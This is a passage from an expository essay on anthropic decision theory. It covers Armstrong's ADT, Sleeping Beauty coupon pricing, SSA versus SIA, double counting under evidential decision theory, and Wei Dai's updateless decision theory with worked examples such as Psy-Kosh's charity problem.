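To reach Armstrong's figure of about 71.7p, she must count 5p for every coupon that either agent buys. That adds 5p on heads and 10p on tails, or 7.5p on average, and £1.075/1.5 is £2/3 plus 5p. This reading has some merit, since a strictly non-indexical agent has no reason to favour her own coupon over the other agent's. But if the liking is a private pleasure, the gap is 3.3p rather than 5p.

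The 2011 version of the example supports the narrower figure. In that version, one of the two agents on tails loses 5p by trading, and Armstrong states that the other doesn't care about this loss. At 60p, agents who ignore the linking refuse to buy, because each expects to lose at least 10p. If they believe their decisions are linked, one expects to gain 10p and the other 5p, so both buy and the belief comes true. At 66p, one expects to gain 1p and the other to lose 4p, so only one would buy and the belief is false. The agent who dislikes trading stops buying at 0.95/1.5, or about 63.3p. The belief therefore fails in a gap of 3.3p just below £2/3, the same width as the gap the private reading gives just above it.

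Inside the gap, believers who like the coupon buy it and the others refuse. On tails the two agents have different tastes half the time, so "we decide alike" is true only half the time. The agents could follow other joint plans, such as buying only if you like the coupon, but they disagree about which is best. The table gives the expected gains at 68p, assuming the liking is private and everyone still gives tails a probability of 1/2.

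| Joint plan at 68p | Before an agent knows her taste | If she likes the coupon | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys | +0.5p | +3p | −2p |
| Buy only if you like it | +1.5p | −5p | +8p |
| Everyone refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, an agent who likes the coupon loses 63p on heads, after counting her 5p of pleasure. On tails her own coupon is worth 37p to her, and the other agent has a 50 per cent chance of making another 32p for the cause, which adds 16p on average and brings the total to 53p. Her average over heads and tails is therefore −5p. An agent who doesn't like the coupon never buys, so nothing happens on heads, and on tails the other agent makes 16p for the cause on average.

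An agent who likes the coupon therefore wants everyone to buy, while an agent who doesn't like it wants only those who do to buy. If they had chosen before finding out their tastes, they would all have picked "buy only if you like it". Armstrong notes in a footnote, without resolving either problem, that agents will prefer different linkings depending on how they value the coupon, and that it isn't clear whether they should decide before or after they learn this.

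### Choosing between linkings

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, "we decide alike" isn't the only self-confirming linking. Armstrong points out that causal decision theory has one too. If each player believes the other's choice is independent of hers, both defect, and nothing that happens contradicts their belief. Choosing between the two linkings is easy because both players prefer $3 to $1.

But a self-confirming linking can also leave everyone worse off than causal reasoning would. *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo 2018) describes a game in which two players, here called Ann and Bob, each choose *a* or *b*. If Ann chooses *a*, both get nothing. If she chooses *b*, both get 2 if Bob chooses *a* and 1 if he chooses *b*. Players who believe that they will choose the same letter both choose *b* and get 1 each. Their belief comes true, but causal reasoners would get 2 each, because *b*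 is always better for Ann and *a* is never worse for Bob.

Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore concentrate on symmetric games, in which swapping the players' choices swaps their payoffs. They call an action superrationally justifiable if, when everyone chooses the same action, no other action would give any player more. A symmetric game always has such an action, because players who all do the same thing get the same payoff and so can't disagree about which shared action is best.

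Sometimes the best shared action is to randomise. Hofstadter imagines a billion-dollar prize that goes to one of twenty people, but only if exactly one of them sends a telegram. If they all send one or all stay silent, nobody wins. Superrational players would each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen number. Somebody then wins about 38 per cent of the time, and everyone has the same chance of winning.

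Symmetry settles how to share the prize in that case, but not in the Battle of the Sexes, a standard game in which a couple would rather go out together than apart but disagree about where to go. Suppose that Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1 if they both go to the boxing, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 2 if they both go to the ballet, and they get nothing if they go to different places. If both believe "we decide alike", Ann goes to the boxing and Bob goes to the ballet, so the belief is false and they get nothing.

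"We both go to the boxing" would be self-confirming, and so would "we both go to the ballet". Both Ann and Bob would rather spend the evening together than apart, but Ann prefers the boxing and Bob the ballet. Tohmé and Viglizzo show that this game has no superrational solution, even if the players may randomise. They mistakenly say that Ann does best if both players choose boxing with probability 1/3, and Bob if both choose it with probability 2/3. Those are the probabilities at which each does worst. Their conclusion still holds, because Ann does best at probability 1 and Bob at probability 0, so they still disagree.

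A public coin toss would give Ann and Bob 1.5 each on average, but they would first have to agree to abide by it. Even odds look fair only because their payoffs are symmetric. If the boxing were worth 10 to Ann, she could argue for going there more often because the total gain would be larger, and Bob could reply that he has no reason to give up his evenings for her benefit. They can't use ADT to decide what to do until they agree on a way to divide the gains, and Armstrong explicitly sets aside the question of negotiation.

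Some theorists have tried to extend superrationality to games like this. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) does so by having each player reason about what the others would have done if that player had chosen differently. The method picks out at most one outcome, and in some games none.

UDT, the more general theory, has the same problem. In a comment on Armstrong's forum post *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, someone who had worked on UDT sorted its problems into four levels. He considered the lowest level, which includes uncertainty about which copy you are, definitively solved. He put bargaining and blackmail at the highest level, where he thought researchers had only "a few glimpses" of an answer. Beauty's copies avoid the problem when they work for the same cause, because they rank every joint decision the same way and have nothing to bargain over.

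## Forming self-locating beliefs first and then acting on them

Armstrong's agents choose without asking how likely it is that today is Monday. In decision theory, an agent usually decides first what to believe about the world and her place in it, then picks the act that does best by those beliefs. People who want to keep this order think Beauty's question about the coin has an answer that doesn't depend on what she wants or what anyone offers to sell her. If she stopped caring about her other waking, she would pay a different price for the coupon under ADT, but she would have learned nothing about the coin.

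### Arguments about belief alone

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, defends SIA over SSA, partly with an argument from Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius that he finds compelling. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. When she wakes, there are four possibilities (heads or tails, Monday or Tuesday), and she should give each a probability of 1/4. A minute later, the researchers tell her that she is not in the heads-and-Tuesday case. The other three possibilities are still equally likely, so heads now gets 1/3. In the original experiment, Beauty can rule out the heads-and-Tuesday case as soon as she wakes, because she would have been asleep. The extra minute doesn't seem to matter, so heads should get 1/3 there too.

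A halfer can reply that the two cases differ. In the changed experiment, Beauty might have heard that it was Tuesday after heads, but in the original she could never have found this out, because she would have been asleep. The argument therefore works only if being awake is itself evidence. Carlsmith thinks it is, because somebody in Beauty's position was bound to exist, but it didn't have to be her. He pictures each of us as one of many possible people in a hat, with a better chance of being drawn if the world makes more draws. He admits that this picture is odd and that he can't say what the hat is.

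DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, reaches both rules from one formula. Assume that you are equally likely to be any of the observers in a given world. The probability that you exist there and see what you now see is then

(chance that you exist in that world) × (observers with your evidence ÷ all observers).

If you were certain to exist in any world with observers, the first factor is 1 and the formula gives SSA with everyone in the reference class. If your chance of existing is proportional to the number of observers, that number cancels and leaves the count of observers with your evidence, which gives SIA. In the incubator, everyone has the same evidence, so the second factor is 1 for both heads and tails. Heads therefore gets 1/2 if you were certain to exist, and 1/3 if you were twice as likely to exist in the world with two people.

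The two rules differ over how likely you were to exist, which DiGiovanni calls a strange quantity. Based on this argument, he finds SSA somewhat more compelling, and he also has some sympathy for the minimal reference class, so he and Carlsmith don't agree on a rule. But both can argue for a rule without knowing what Beauty cares about or what bets she will face.

### Four pairings and three prices

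Beauty still needs a decision theory to turn her belief into a price. Suppose she cares equally about money gained at either waking. When she evaluates the coupon that costs *x* and pays £1 on tails, she counts both tails purchases under EDT but only her current purchase under CDT.

| Pairing | Expected gain from buying | Indifference price |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* | £1/2 |
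| CDT with SIA | 2/3 × (1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* | £2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* | £2/3 |
| EDT with SIA | 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* | £4/5 |

On Sunday, Beauty would plan to pay up to £2/3 for each coupon, and the causal thirder and the evidential halfer would pay the same. The causal halfer refuses good offers, such as the coupon at 60p. The evidential thirder pays too much. At 75p she expects a gain of about 8p, but she loses 75p on heads and makes only 50p on tails, an average loss of 12.5p. With *N* wakings on tails, she bets as if the odds on tails were *N*² to 1, while the causal thirder and the evidential halfer bet at *N* to 1.

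We therefore can't infer Beauty's beliefs from her price alone, and an ADT agent with no opinion about what day it is would also stop buying at £2/3. The price depends on her values too. If the evidential thirder averages over her wakings instead of adding them up, her gain on tails falls from 2(1 − *x*) to 1 − *x*, and her price drops from 80p to 67p.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes a Beauty whose choices would reveal her beliefs more clearly. She cares only about the very near future, and the researchers reward her immediately with chocolate. She doesn't care what happens at other wakings, so the share of a chocolate bar she would stake on tails is her probability for tails. But a thirder and a halfer would each bet according to their own beliefs and be satisfied with the bet, and Conitzer doubts that such a restricted case can show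 which of them is right.

### Do better beliefs earn more money?

Conitzer also proves that in what he calls additive games, a thirder who follows CDT always gets the highest possible expected payout, judged ex ante (before the experiment begins), while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't. In these games, Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and each choice adds the same amount to her total payout whatever she chooses at her other wakings. The coupon meets both conditions.

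The proof compares how much weight each waking gets. Ex ante, a dollar won at a particular waking counts in proportion to the probability of the coin result that leads to it, so the heads waking and the two tails wakings each have a weight of 1/2. A thirder gives each a weight of 1/3, which scales all the weights down by the same factor and leaves the same act best. A halfer gives the heads waking 1/2 and each tails waking 1/4, so she puts too little weight on tails.

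In Conitzer's example, pressing Left pays $3 at a heads waking, pressing Right pays $2 at a tails waking, and the other presses pay nothing. The halfer expects $1.50 from Left and $1 from Right, so she presses Left. But always pressing Right earns $2 on average ($4 on tails and nothing on heads), while always pressing Left earns $1.50. The thirder expects $1 from Left and $1.33 from Right, so she correctly presses Right.

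The result does not hold for a thirder who follows EDT. If Left pays $5 instead of $3, always pressing Left is the better plan, worth $2.50 on average. But she presses Right because she expects 2/3 × $4 = $2.67 from it and only 1/3 × $5 = $1.67 from Left.

Other games seem to favour halfers. In one that James Shaw published in 2013, Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails. On heads, she gets $400 for pressing Left or $200 for pressing Right. On tails, she gets a single payment for all four days. It is $200 if she always presses Right, or if she presses Left on Monday and Right at least once afterwards. Otherwise it is $100. Beauty assumes that her presses on the other days all match.

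A causal thirder gives heads a probability of 1/5. If her other presses are Left, she expects $160 from Left and $180 from Right. If they are Right, she expects $180 from Left and $200 from Right. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $200, although always pressing Left would earn $250 on average. A causal halfer presses Left because it pays $200 more than Right if the coin lands heads, and she gives heads a probability of 1/2.

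Conitzer replies with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes three times. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Again she assumes that her other two presses match. On any given day, pressing Right earns her an extra $100 whether the other two are both Left or both Right, so she always presses Right and gets $100 instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left. Halfers and thirders agree about everything in this game, including that each day has a probability of 1/3, so her loss comes from failing to coordinate with herself.

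Conitzer then adds a biased coin. If it lands heads, which has a probability of 99 per cent, Beauty plays the same game. If it lands tails, she gets $100 each time she presses Left. A Beauty who mistakenly thinks tails has the 99 per cent probability presses Left and earns $201 on average, while one who knows the true bias presses Right and earns $99. The first Beauty's higher earnings are no reason to conclude that the coin usually lands tails.

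So Shaw's game doesn't show that causal thirders have the wrong beliefs. His evidential thirder is a harder case for Conitzer's explanation, because she treats all four presses as one choice and so has no trouble coordinating them. She also presses Right, expecting $200 from it and $160 from the alternative. Her mistake, judged ex ante, comes from giving the tails world four times the weight of the heads world even though tails leads to only one payment.

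### Other ways to match the best plan

A causal thirder can also do well in games that aren't additive. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from Piccione and Rubinstein's older result that the best ex ante policy is always compatible with CDT and thirding if the only choices linked to the agent's own are those of exact copies.

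CDT can be compatible with the best plan and also with a worse one. In Conitzer's game without a coin, suppose Beauty may randomise separately at each waking. Her best plan is to press Right about 15 per cent of the time, which earns her about $221 on average. If she believes her other selves are following this plan, Left and Right are worth the same to her now, so CDT permits her to follow it too. But if she believes they always press Right, CDT requires her to press Right as well, and she ends up with $100.

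*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies CDT with thirding, but pairs EDT with "generalized double halving", which corresponds to SSA with the minimal reference class. Under this rule, Beauty's evidence only rules out worlds in which nobody has that evidence, and the remaining worlds keep their outside probabilities. EDT then adds up the linked purchases, which counts each waking once.

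Oesterheld and Conitzer have proved that this pairing can match the best ex ante policy. As DiGiovanni understands the proof, it requires that the agents who choose as you do are exactly the agents who share your evidence, and that you care about their payoffs as much as your own. A selfish agent doesn't meet the second condition, and the first can fail in two ways.

Agents may make the same choice even if some of their evidence differs. Conitzer gives an example with a three-sided coin, illustrated here with coloured rooms. On heads Beauty wakes once in a red room, on tails once in a blue room, and on edge once in each. Each time she wakes, she presses either Left, which pays $3 if the coin landed heads or tails, or Right, which pays $2 if it landed on edge. Always pressing Left earns $2 on average, and always pressing Right earns $1.33. In the red room, she rules out tails and gives heads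 and edge 1/2 each. The choice in the blue room mirrors this one, so she expects to press the same button in both. She therefore values Right at 1/2 × $4 = $2 and Left at 1/2 × $3 = $1.50, and presses Right. Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential reasoners relies on the same kind of symmetry.

Agents may also share their evidence without always choosing alike. DiGiovanni imagines ten people in separate cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, they all do. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins some amount on heads and loses $1 on tails. If they all accept, one person wins on heads and ten lose on tails, so they should all refuse unless the prize is more than $10.

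Suppose you have a red jacket and care equally about everyone, but think your choice settles the choices of only about half of the other nine people. Accepting then costs the group about $5.50 on tails. With the minimal class, tails has a probability of 1/2, so you accept any prize above $5.50. Under SIA, tails is ten times as likely as heads, so you accept only prizes above $55. Neither rule gives the right answer, $10. The minimal class would give it only if your choice settled the choices of all nine others, and SIA only if it settled none of them.

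Cooper and colleagues explore what CDT can recommend if we adjust the agent's beliefs about where she is. They start from Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box containing $1,000. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. But suppose you think there is an even chance that you are a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast. Taking one box then has a 1/2 chance of causing the predictor to put in the million, and a 1/2 chance of costing you $1,000. On average it leaves you $499,500 better off, so CDT recommends it.

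They then ask whether this works whenever something in the world depends on the agent's policy. If the dependence has the right polynomial form, a fixed number of imaginary simulations reproduces it exactly. If it is merely continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes. If it is differentiable, they can assign self-locating beliefs that make the best policy compatible with CDT without describing any simulations. But if the dependence jumps, there are problems where no reasonable set of self-locating beliefs will always make the best policy compatible with CDT. They also need the actions at different times to be independent once the policies are fixed.

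The beliefs an agent forms this way can be surprising. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora decides twice. Theodora tends to think like Dorothea, but imperfectly. Dorothea can model her as running three simulations of Dorothea for each decision and following their majority vote five times out of six. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so by thirding Dorothea should be 6/7 confident that she is a simulation in her sister's head. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent may have reason to identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does. That is more plausible for an accurate predictor than for a sister who only thinks similarly.

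### Counting the same evidence twice

The evidential thirder's price of 80p looks like a mistake because she uses the two tails wakings twice. They first raise her probability of tails to 2/3, and then double what she expects to gain if the coin landed tails. Paul Christiano argues in *EDT with updating double counts* that EDT has this problem with ordinary evidence too, even when the number of observers is fixed.

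You initially assign a probability of 1/2 to a mathematical statement. You then check it with a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time, and the output is "true". Somebody offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. It seems obvious that you should refuse, since a 99 per cent chance of winning $1 doesn't make up for a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

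Christiano adds that the universe is very large and contains *N* copies of you with calculators of their own, and that you care about the total winnings of all the copies. If the statement is true, 0.99*N* of them see "true" and bet as you do. If it is false, only 0.01*N* do. An evidential reasoner who has already updated to 99 per cent then calculates

0.99 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 = $0.88*N*,

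and accepts. The calculator's report has multiplied the odds by 99 once through updating and again through the number of copies, giving 9,801 to 1, or a probability of about 99.99 per cent. Using the original probability of 1/2 and counting copies once gives 0.495*N* − 5*N*, an average loss of about $4.50*N*.

Christiano keeps EDT but drops the step of updating before calculating expected utility. In his view, updating describes what happens within that calculation, when the agent counts the copies who share her evidence. If "belief" means the odds at which she would bet, then her beliefs are a result of applying EDT, not an input to it.

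The minimal reference class also leads to the right bet, but you would make that bet without becoming more confident in the statement. In a universe this large, some copy of you sees a 99 per cent reliable calculator display "true" whether or not the statement is true, so seeing "true" rules nothing out. You would therefore still give the statement a probability of 1/2 while happily risking $98 to win $1 on it. Someone who cares about having accurate beliefs will find that hard to accept.

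A commenter on Christiano's post objected that the calculation ignores the copies who see "false". If those copies receive the matching offer, and you assume that your choice also determines theirs, then 99 per cent of the copies win and 1 per cent lose, whether the statement is true or false. You should then bet at 99 to 1, with or without updating. This result depends on who receives an offer and on how widely your choice is linked to other people's.

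Lukas Finnveden added a more extreme example in the comments. You can donate $10 to charity or spend it on a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100 for the same charity. You can also cheaply make a thousand copies of yourself with exactly your present evidence, and you plan to do so only if you win. Under SIA, the winning world gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 and the losing world 0.99, so if you adopt the plan, you should be 91 per cent confident of winning. An EDT agent therefore values the plan at about $91 and chooses it over donating the $10, although it raises only $1 on average.

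### Whether beliefs have to earn their keep

DiGiovanni accepts that the evidential thirder bets this way, but doesn't think this counts against her beliefs. He calls the opposing view pragmatism, which says that a belief is reasonable only if you use it to choose actions and those actions meet the standards of a good decision theory. He asks whether someone who made only one decision in their life, with no run of bets to average over and no chance of a Dutch book, would have no reason to believe one thing over another. He also notes that Christiano lets considerations such as simplicity guide an agent's starting probabilities, and he sees no principled reason to exclude similar considerations from the choice of an update rule.

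His other argument starts from the fact that double counting is a problem only for agents who follow EDT and care about their copies. If they avoid it by changing what they believe, their view of the coin will depend on their ethics and their decision theory. If Beauty were unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT, she would have to be partly a thirder and partly a halfer, in proportion to her confidence in each theory, although neither theory is about coins. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject where beliefs should track values in this way. He quotes Carlsmith, who was surprised that people would contort their beliefs to get the bets they want, "instead of just, you know, betting that way".

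A drawback of this defence is that Beauty's belief no longer determines her bets if she keeps her probability of 1/3 for heads but bets as she would have planned on Sunday. DiGiovanni answers that she should commit to the plan beforehand if she gets the chance, and use her updated beliefs if she doesn't.

DiGiovanni returned to the general point in March 2026 in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni, 2026). He describes a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game because it feels right, then concludes that the winning outcomes must be more likely. He argues that a feeling about what to choose can help us look for reasons but isn't itself a reason. This argument counts against choosing a reference class just because it produces the right price for a coupon, and perhaps against Dorothea's simulations. It is less effective against Christiano, who can refuse the calculator bet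 on the grounds that the copies who take it lose money on average, which doesn't depend on any view about self-location.

In April 2026, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, Finnveden agreed with Christiano about the errors. He called them "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors" and thought they probably exposed evidential reasoners to Dutch books that causal reasoners avoid. He was less sure about the obvious fix, which is to choose by a fixed prior and never update it, because he doesn't have a complete and consistent prior and would have to do some reasoning to build one.

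That reasoning can cause the same problem. In another of Finnveden's examples, two mathematical statements are independent and each has a probability of 1/2. You try to prove the first, while a copy of you elsewhere tries to prove the second. Each of you succeeds if your statement is true, and can then bet that both are true. Once you have proved the first, the probability that both are true is 1/2. If they are, both of you win the bet, and if the second is false, only you lose it, so you bet at 2 to 1. But of the four equally likely cases, the one where both statements are true has two successful provers, and the two where exactly one is true have one each, so the fair odds are even.

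One person replied that the evidential reasoner's bets in such cases aren't obviously wrong, and that the lottery plan looks bad because EDT picks whichever act would be the best news. Another suggested that agents whose choices are linked must already share the beliefs they need to reason this way, so those beliefs couldn't produce a double count. Finnveden found this plausible but not very robust, because agents might build their priors from different starting points and still make linked choices.

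## Choosing what an algorithm outputs wherever it runs

Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids the evidential thirder's double counting by not updating. Puzzles about anthropic reasoning first led Wei Dai to UDT, which he proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), two years before Armstrong's first posts on ADT. Armstrong presents ADT as the anthropic version of both UDT and a close relative, functional decision theory.

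### The agent as a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision-making program of an AI. The program, S, has access to its own source code. It receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, its decision. To choose, it considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other output Z.

The choice of Y immediately affects any larger program that runs S on X as one of its steps, because that program receives Y and may do something different as a result. Other consequences are purely logical. If a second program always gives the same output as S, it also returns Y on X, even though neither program runs the other. A program can also agree with S on only some inputs.

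Dai then treats the physical universe as a huge program that runs S somewhere inside it. An agent who doesn't know which universe is real has a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on. Running one of them produces an execution history, a complete record of what happens in that world. The agent's preferences are a utility function *U* over these histories. S then works as follows:

1. It takes its input X and considers each possible output Y in turn.
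2. For each Y, it works out which histories E1, E2, ... the programs would have if S returned Y on X. If it can't be certain, it gives the possible combinations of histories a probability distribution, *P*<sub>Y</sub>.
3. It calculates the expected utility, the sum of *P*<sub>Y</sub>(E1, E2, ...) × *U*(E1, E2, ...) over all the combinations.
4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

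The calculation is simpler if what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Each program then gets a weight, which works like an ordinary probability, and S adds up the weighted utilities. But a poet who wants her work to survive in at least one world, and doesn't care in how many, can't score each world separately.

### Beauty's two programs

Beauty's problem involves only two programs, each with a weight of 1/2. In the heads program, S runs once on the input Beauty has when she wakes, and if it returns "buy", her cause loses *x*. In the tails program, S runs twice on the same input, and each "buy" gains her cause 1 − *x*. The weighted sum is the same as for Beauty's Sunday plan, so the price is also £2/3.

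This calculation doesn't use the probability that today is Tuesday. Beauty is choosing what S returns on this input, and her choice takes effect everywhere S runs on it, so its effects count once for each of those places.

Suppose she now learns that it is Monday. This becomes part of her input, and S runs on the new input once in each program. Buying is worth 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*, so her price drops to 50p. A thirder would reach the same price by updating, but here we only need to count where the new input occurs.

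Dai uses an urn to show that S can also learn from ordinary evidence this way. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and somebody draws them one at a time. Before each draw, S states a probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its accuracy. Suppose the first ball is red. Half of the possible orders begin with a red ball, and S runs on the input "red" only in those. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of them. S's output on this input makes no difference in the other orders, so S can ignore them, and its best output is 4/9. An ordinary reasoner would give the same answer after updating.

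The two methods can disagree when S never runs on X in some world, but what happens in that world still depends on what S would return on X. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, in which S starts with $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks S for $100. On tails, it pays S $10,000, but only if it predicts that S would have paid on heads. If the predictor is reliable, paying leaves S with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so S pays. An agent that first updated on heads would see only a loss of $100 and refuse. Whether S is right to pay is a separate dispute.

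In the 2009 version of UDT, S chooses one output for the input it has received. This can fail when the outputs for different inputs have to be coordinated. Suppose two copies wake in rooms marked 1 and 2, and they win a prize only if one presses the left button and the other presses the right. If each considers only her own room number, she has no reason to prefer either button. Later versions therefore choose a complete policy, such as "left in room 1, right in room 2". A comment on Dai's post describes a similar approach, in which S works out and returns the output its creator would have listed for X, if the creator had had enough time and computing power to make a table of the best output for every possible input.

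### Ten people and a coin

The same conflict between planning and updating can arise without copies, predictors or memory-erasing drugs. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives a simple version of an example from a forum user called Psy-Kosh.

Ten people want to raise money for a charity. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of them at random to be a decider. If it lands tails, he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If they all say nay, he donates $700. If they all say yea, he donates $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they disagree, he donates nothing.

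Suppose the ten can agree on a plan beforehand. If they all promise to say yea, the expected donation is 1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × $100 = $550. If they promise to say nay, it is $700, so they choose nay.

One of them then learns that she is a decider. She was nine times as likely to be one on tails as on heads, so she is now 90 per cent confident of tails. If the other deciders answer as she does, saying yea yields an expected 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. Every decider can reason this way, so they all want to abandon the plan, even though their goals haven't changed and they have learned only an ordinary fact.

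The post asks what is wrong with the second calculation, and gives no credit for answering that UDT requires "nay". The 90 per cent figure is correct, although some commenters blamed it. The mistake is easier to find if we list the possibilities. The coin has two results, and for each of them any of the ten people could be the odd one out (the only decider on heads or the only non-decider on tails), which makes 20 equally likely cases.

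| From one person's point of view | Cases out of 20 | If deciders say yea | If deciders say nay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, and she is a decider | 9 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Heads, and she is a decider | 1 | $100 | $700 |
| Tails, and she is not | 1 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Heads, and she is not | 9 | $100 | $700 |

The $910 is the average donation for "yea" over the ten cases in which she is a decider. Over the other ten, the average is $190, so the average over all twenty is $550, as in the original plan. She leaves out the other ten cases because she has no say in them. But to reach $910, she had to assume that the other deciders reason as she does, since a single dissenter on tails would reduce the donation to nothing. If she can infer what the other deciders say from her own reasoning when she is one of them, she can also infer it when she isn't, so she can't use that inference only in the cases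 where she is a decider.

One commenter noticed that, whichever way the coin lands, nine of the ten people will guess it correctly from what the organiser tells them. If it lands tails, the nine who are right are the deciders, but if it lands heads, the only decider is the one who is wrong. So each person is right 90 per cent of the time, but the deciders are right only half of the time.

The evidence would be worth acting on if the same person always made the decision. In another commenter's variant, an outsider opens one of the ten doors and answers for everybody. If she picks a door at random and finds a decider, she should say yea and expect $910. If she finds a non-decider, she should say nay and get $700. Each happens half the time, so she raises $805 on average. But if the organiser always shows her a decider, she learns nothing about the coin from finding one, and she should say nay.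 The deciders in the original problem are in a similar position, because somebody was bound to hear that she was a decider however the coin landed.

Deciders can also keep the update and divide the donation by the number of deciders, so that each counts only her share. According to one comment, each decider then expects 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 from yea and 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140 from nay. These are a fifth of the $550 and $700 in the original plan, because dividing by the number of deciders cancels the extra weight that the update gave to tails. This works, but it is hard to see why anyone would value a donation this way except to undo the update.

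Under CDT, a decider can follow either plan, including the worse one, because she treats the other deciders' answers as fixed. If she expects them to say yea, her own yea is worth $910 and her nay only $70. If she expects them to say nay, her yea is worth $10 and her nay $700.

In Dai's formulation, S runs on the input "you are a decider" once in the heads program and nine times in the tails program. The nine deciders jointly produce one donation, so their runs don't multiply the payoff as Beauty's two purchases did. "Yea" is therefore worth $550 and "nay" $700. How much an extra run of S matters depends on what it adds to the history and how the agent values that.

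*SUDT*, a forum post that sets out a simplified UDT for anthropic problems, describes a more extreme case. A biased coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. There are a million people, and everybody gets the same question on heads, but only one person, chosen at random, gets it on tails. The world is saved if everyone answers "H" on heads, or if the one person answers "T" on tails, and is destroyed otherwise. Anyone who gets the question should conclude that heads is about a thousand times as likely as tails. But if they all act on this and answer "H", the world has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, compared with 999 in 1,000 if they all answer "T".

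These examples do need people to reason alike. *SUDT* stipulates that all million people are experts in the same theory. If Psy-Kosh's deciders each tossed a coin to choose an answer, they would raise about $202 on average, because nine people rarely all agree by chance. Copies are a convenient way to guarantee agreement, but the conflict requires only that the deciders' reasoning is linked and that their number depends on the problem's original coin toss.

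### Functional decision theory

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) separates two ideas within UDT. One is policy selection, which means choosing a complete plan for responding to observations before taking any into account. The other is the use of logical counterfactuals, in which the agent evaluates an act by supposing that her algorithm returns it everywhere the algorithm runs. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Soares later developed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is built around the second idea. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. UDT and FDT usually agree, and FDT can also be written with policy selection. But choosing a function's output doesn't by itself rule out updating first. A thirder who updated and then counted both linked purchases would pay 80p for the coupon,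 like the evidential thirder. ADT therefore corresponds only to versions of FDT that also choose by the original probabilities.

Policy selection isn't enough in the incubator case either. Even a causal reasoner in Sleeping Beauty's position can plan on Sunday for her later selves, but the people in the incubator had no earlier selves who could plan for them. UDT doesn't need Armstrong's imaginary original to do that planning, because the same program runs in every occupied room.

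### What S needs to start with

The toy problems give S a short list of worlds with their weights, the places where it runs in each world, and its own code. Outside such problems, each of these is difficult to obtain.

Dai's design gives S the list of programs it cares about. For Beauty, the list comes from the researchers and the weights from the fair coin. As a default for the general case, Dai suggests including every mathematical structure, since we can't rule out Max Tegmark's hypothesis that they all exist physically. This avoids leaving out the real world but leaves open how much weight each structure should get. In the physicists' dispute that Dai took from Bostrom, the two sides would need to agree on exactly those weights. Somebody also has to translate vague human wishes into a utility function over the histories of programs, which Dai lists as a major open problem.

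S then has to find itself in each world. In a ten-line program, the place where S runs is explicit, but a detailed model of a real universe would describe molecules without labelling any algorithms. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise her own algorithm in another agent if somebody had rewritten it in a different programming language or deliberately disguised it. Partial copies are harder still, such as an opponent who does what you do 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. A good model would have to show how his action depends on both your algorithm and a source of chance, and Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to build one.

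Another version of UDT searches for proofs. It takes a description of the world and of the agent's program, and starts with the best possible outcome. Using the ordinary rules of arithmetic, it searches for a proof that if the program returns a certain policy, the world reaches that outcome. If there is no such proof for any policy, it moves on to the next best outcome. The agent doesn't need a separate method for finding her copies, because any valid proof must already take them into account. But no real computer could run this procedure, since it would have to determine whether a proof exists. The procedure also has trouble with chance, because nobody can prove which way Beauty's coin will land.

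S needs a description of what it is looking for to carry out either kind of search, so Dai gives it access to its own source code. S can't work out everything that follows from the code, so Dai adds a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the remaining consequences, but doesn't specify how it would do this. The ten people in Psy-Kosh's problem have no source code to consult, so they can only judge from experience, or from what the organiser tells them, whether the others think as they do.

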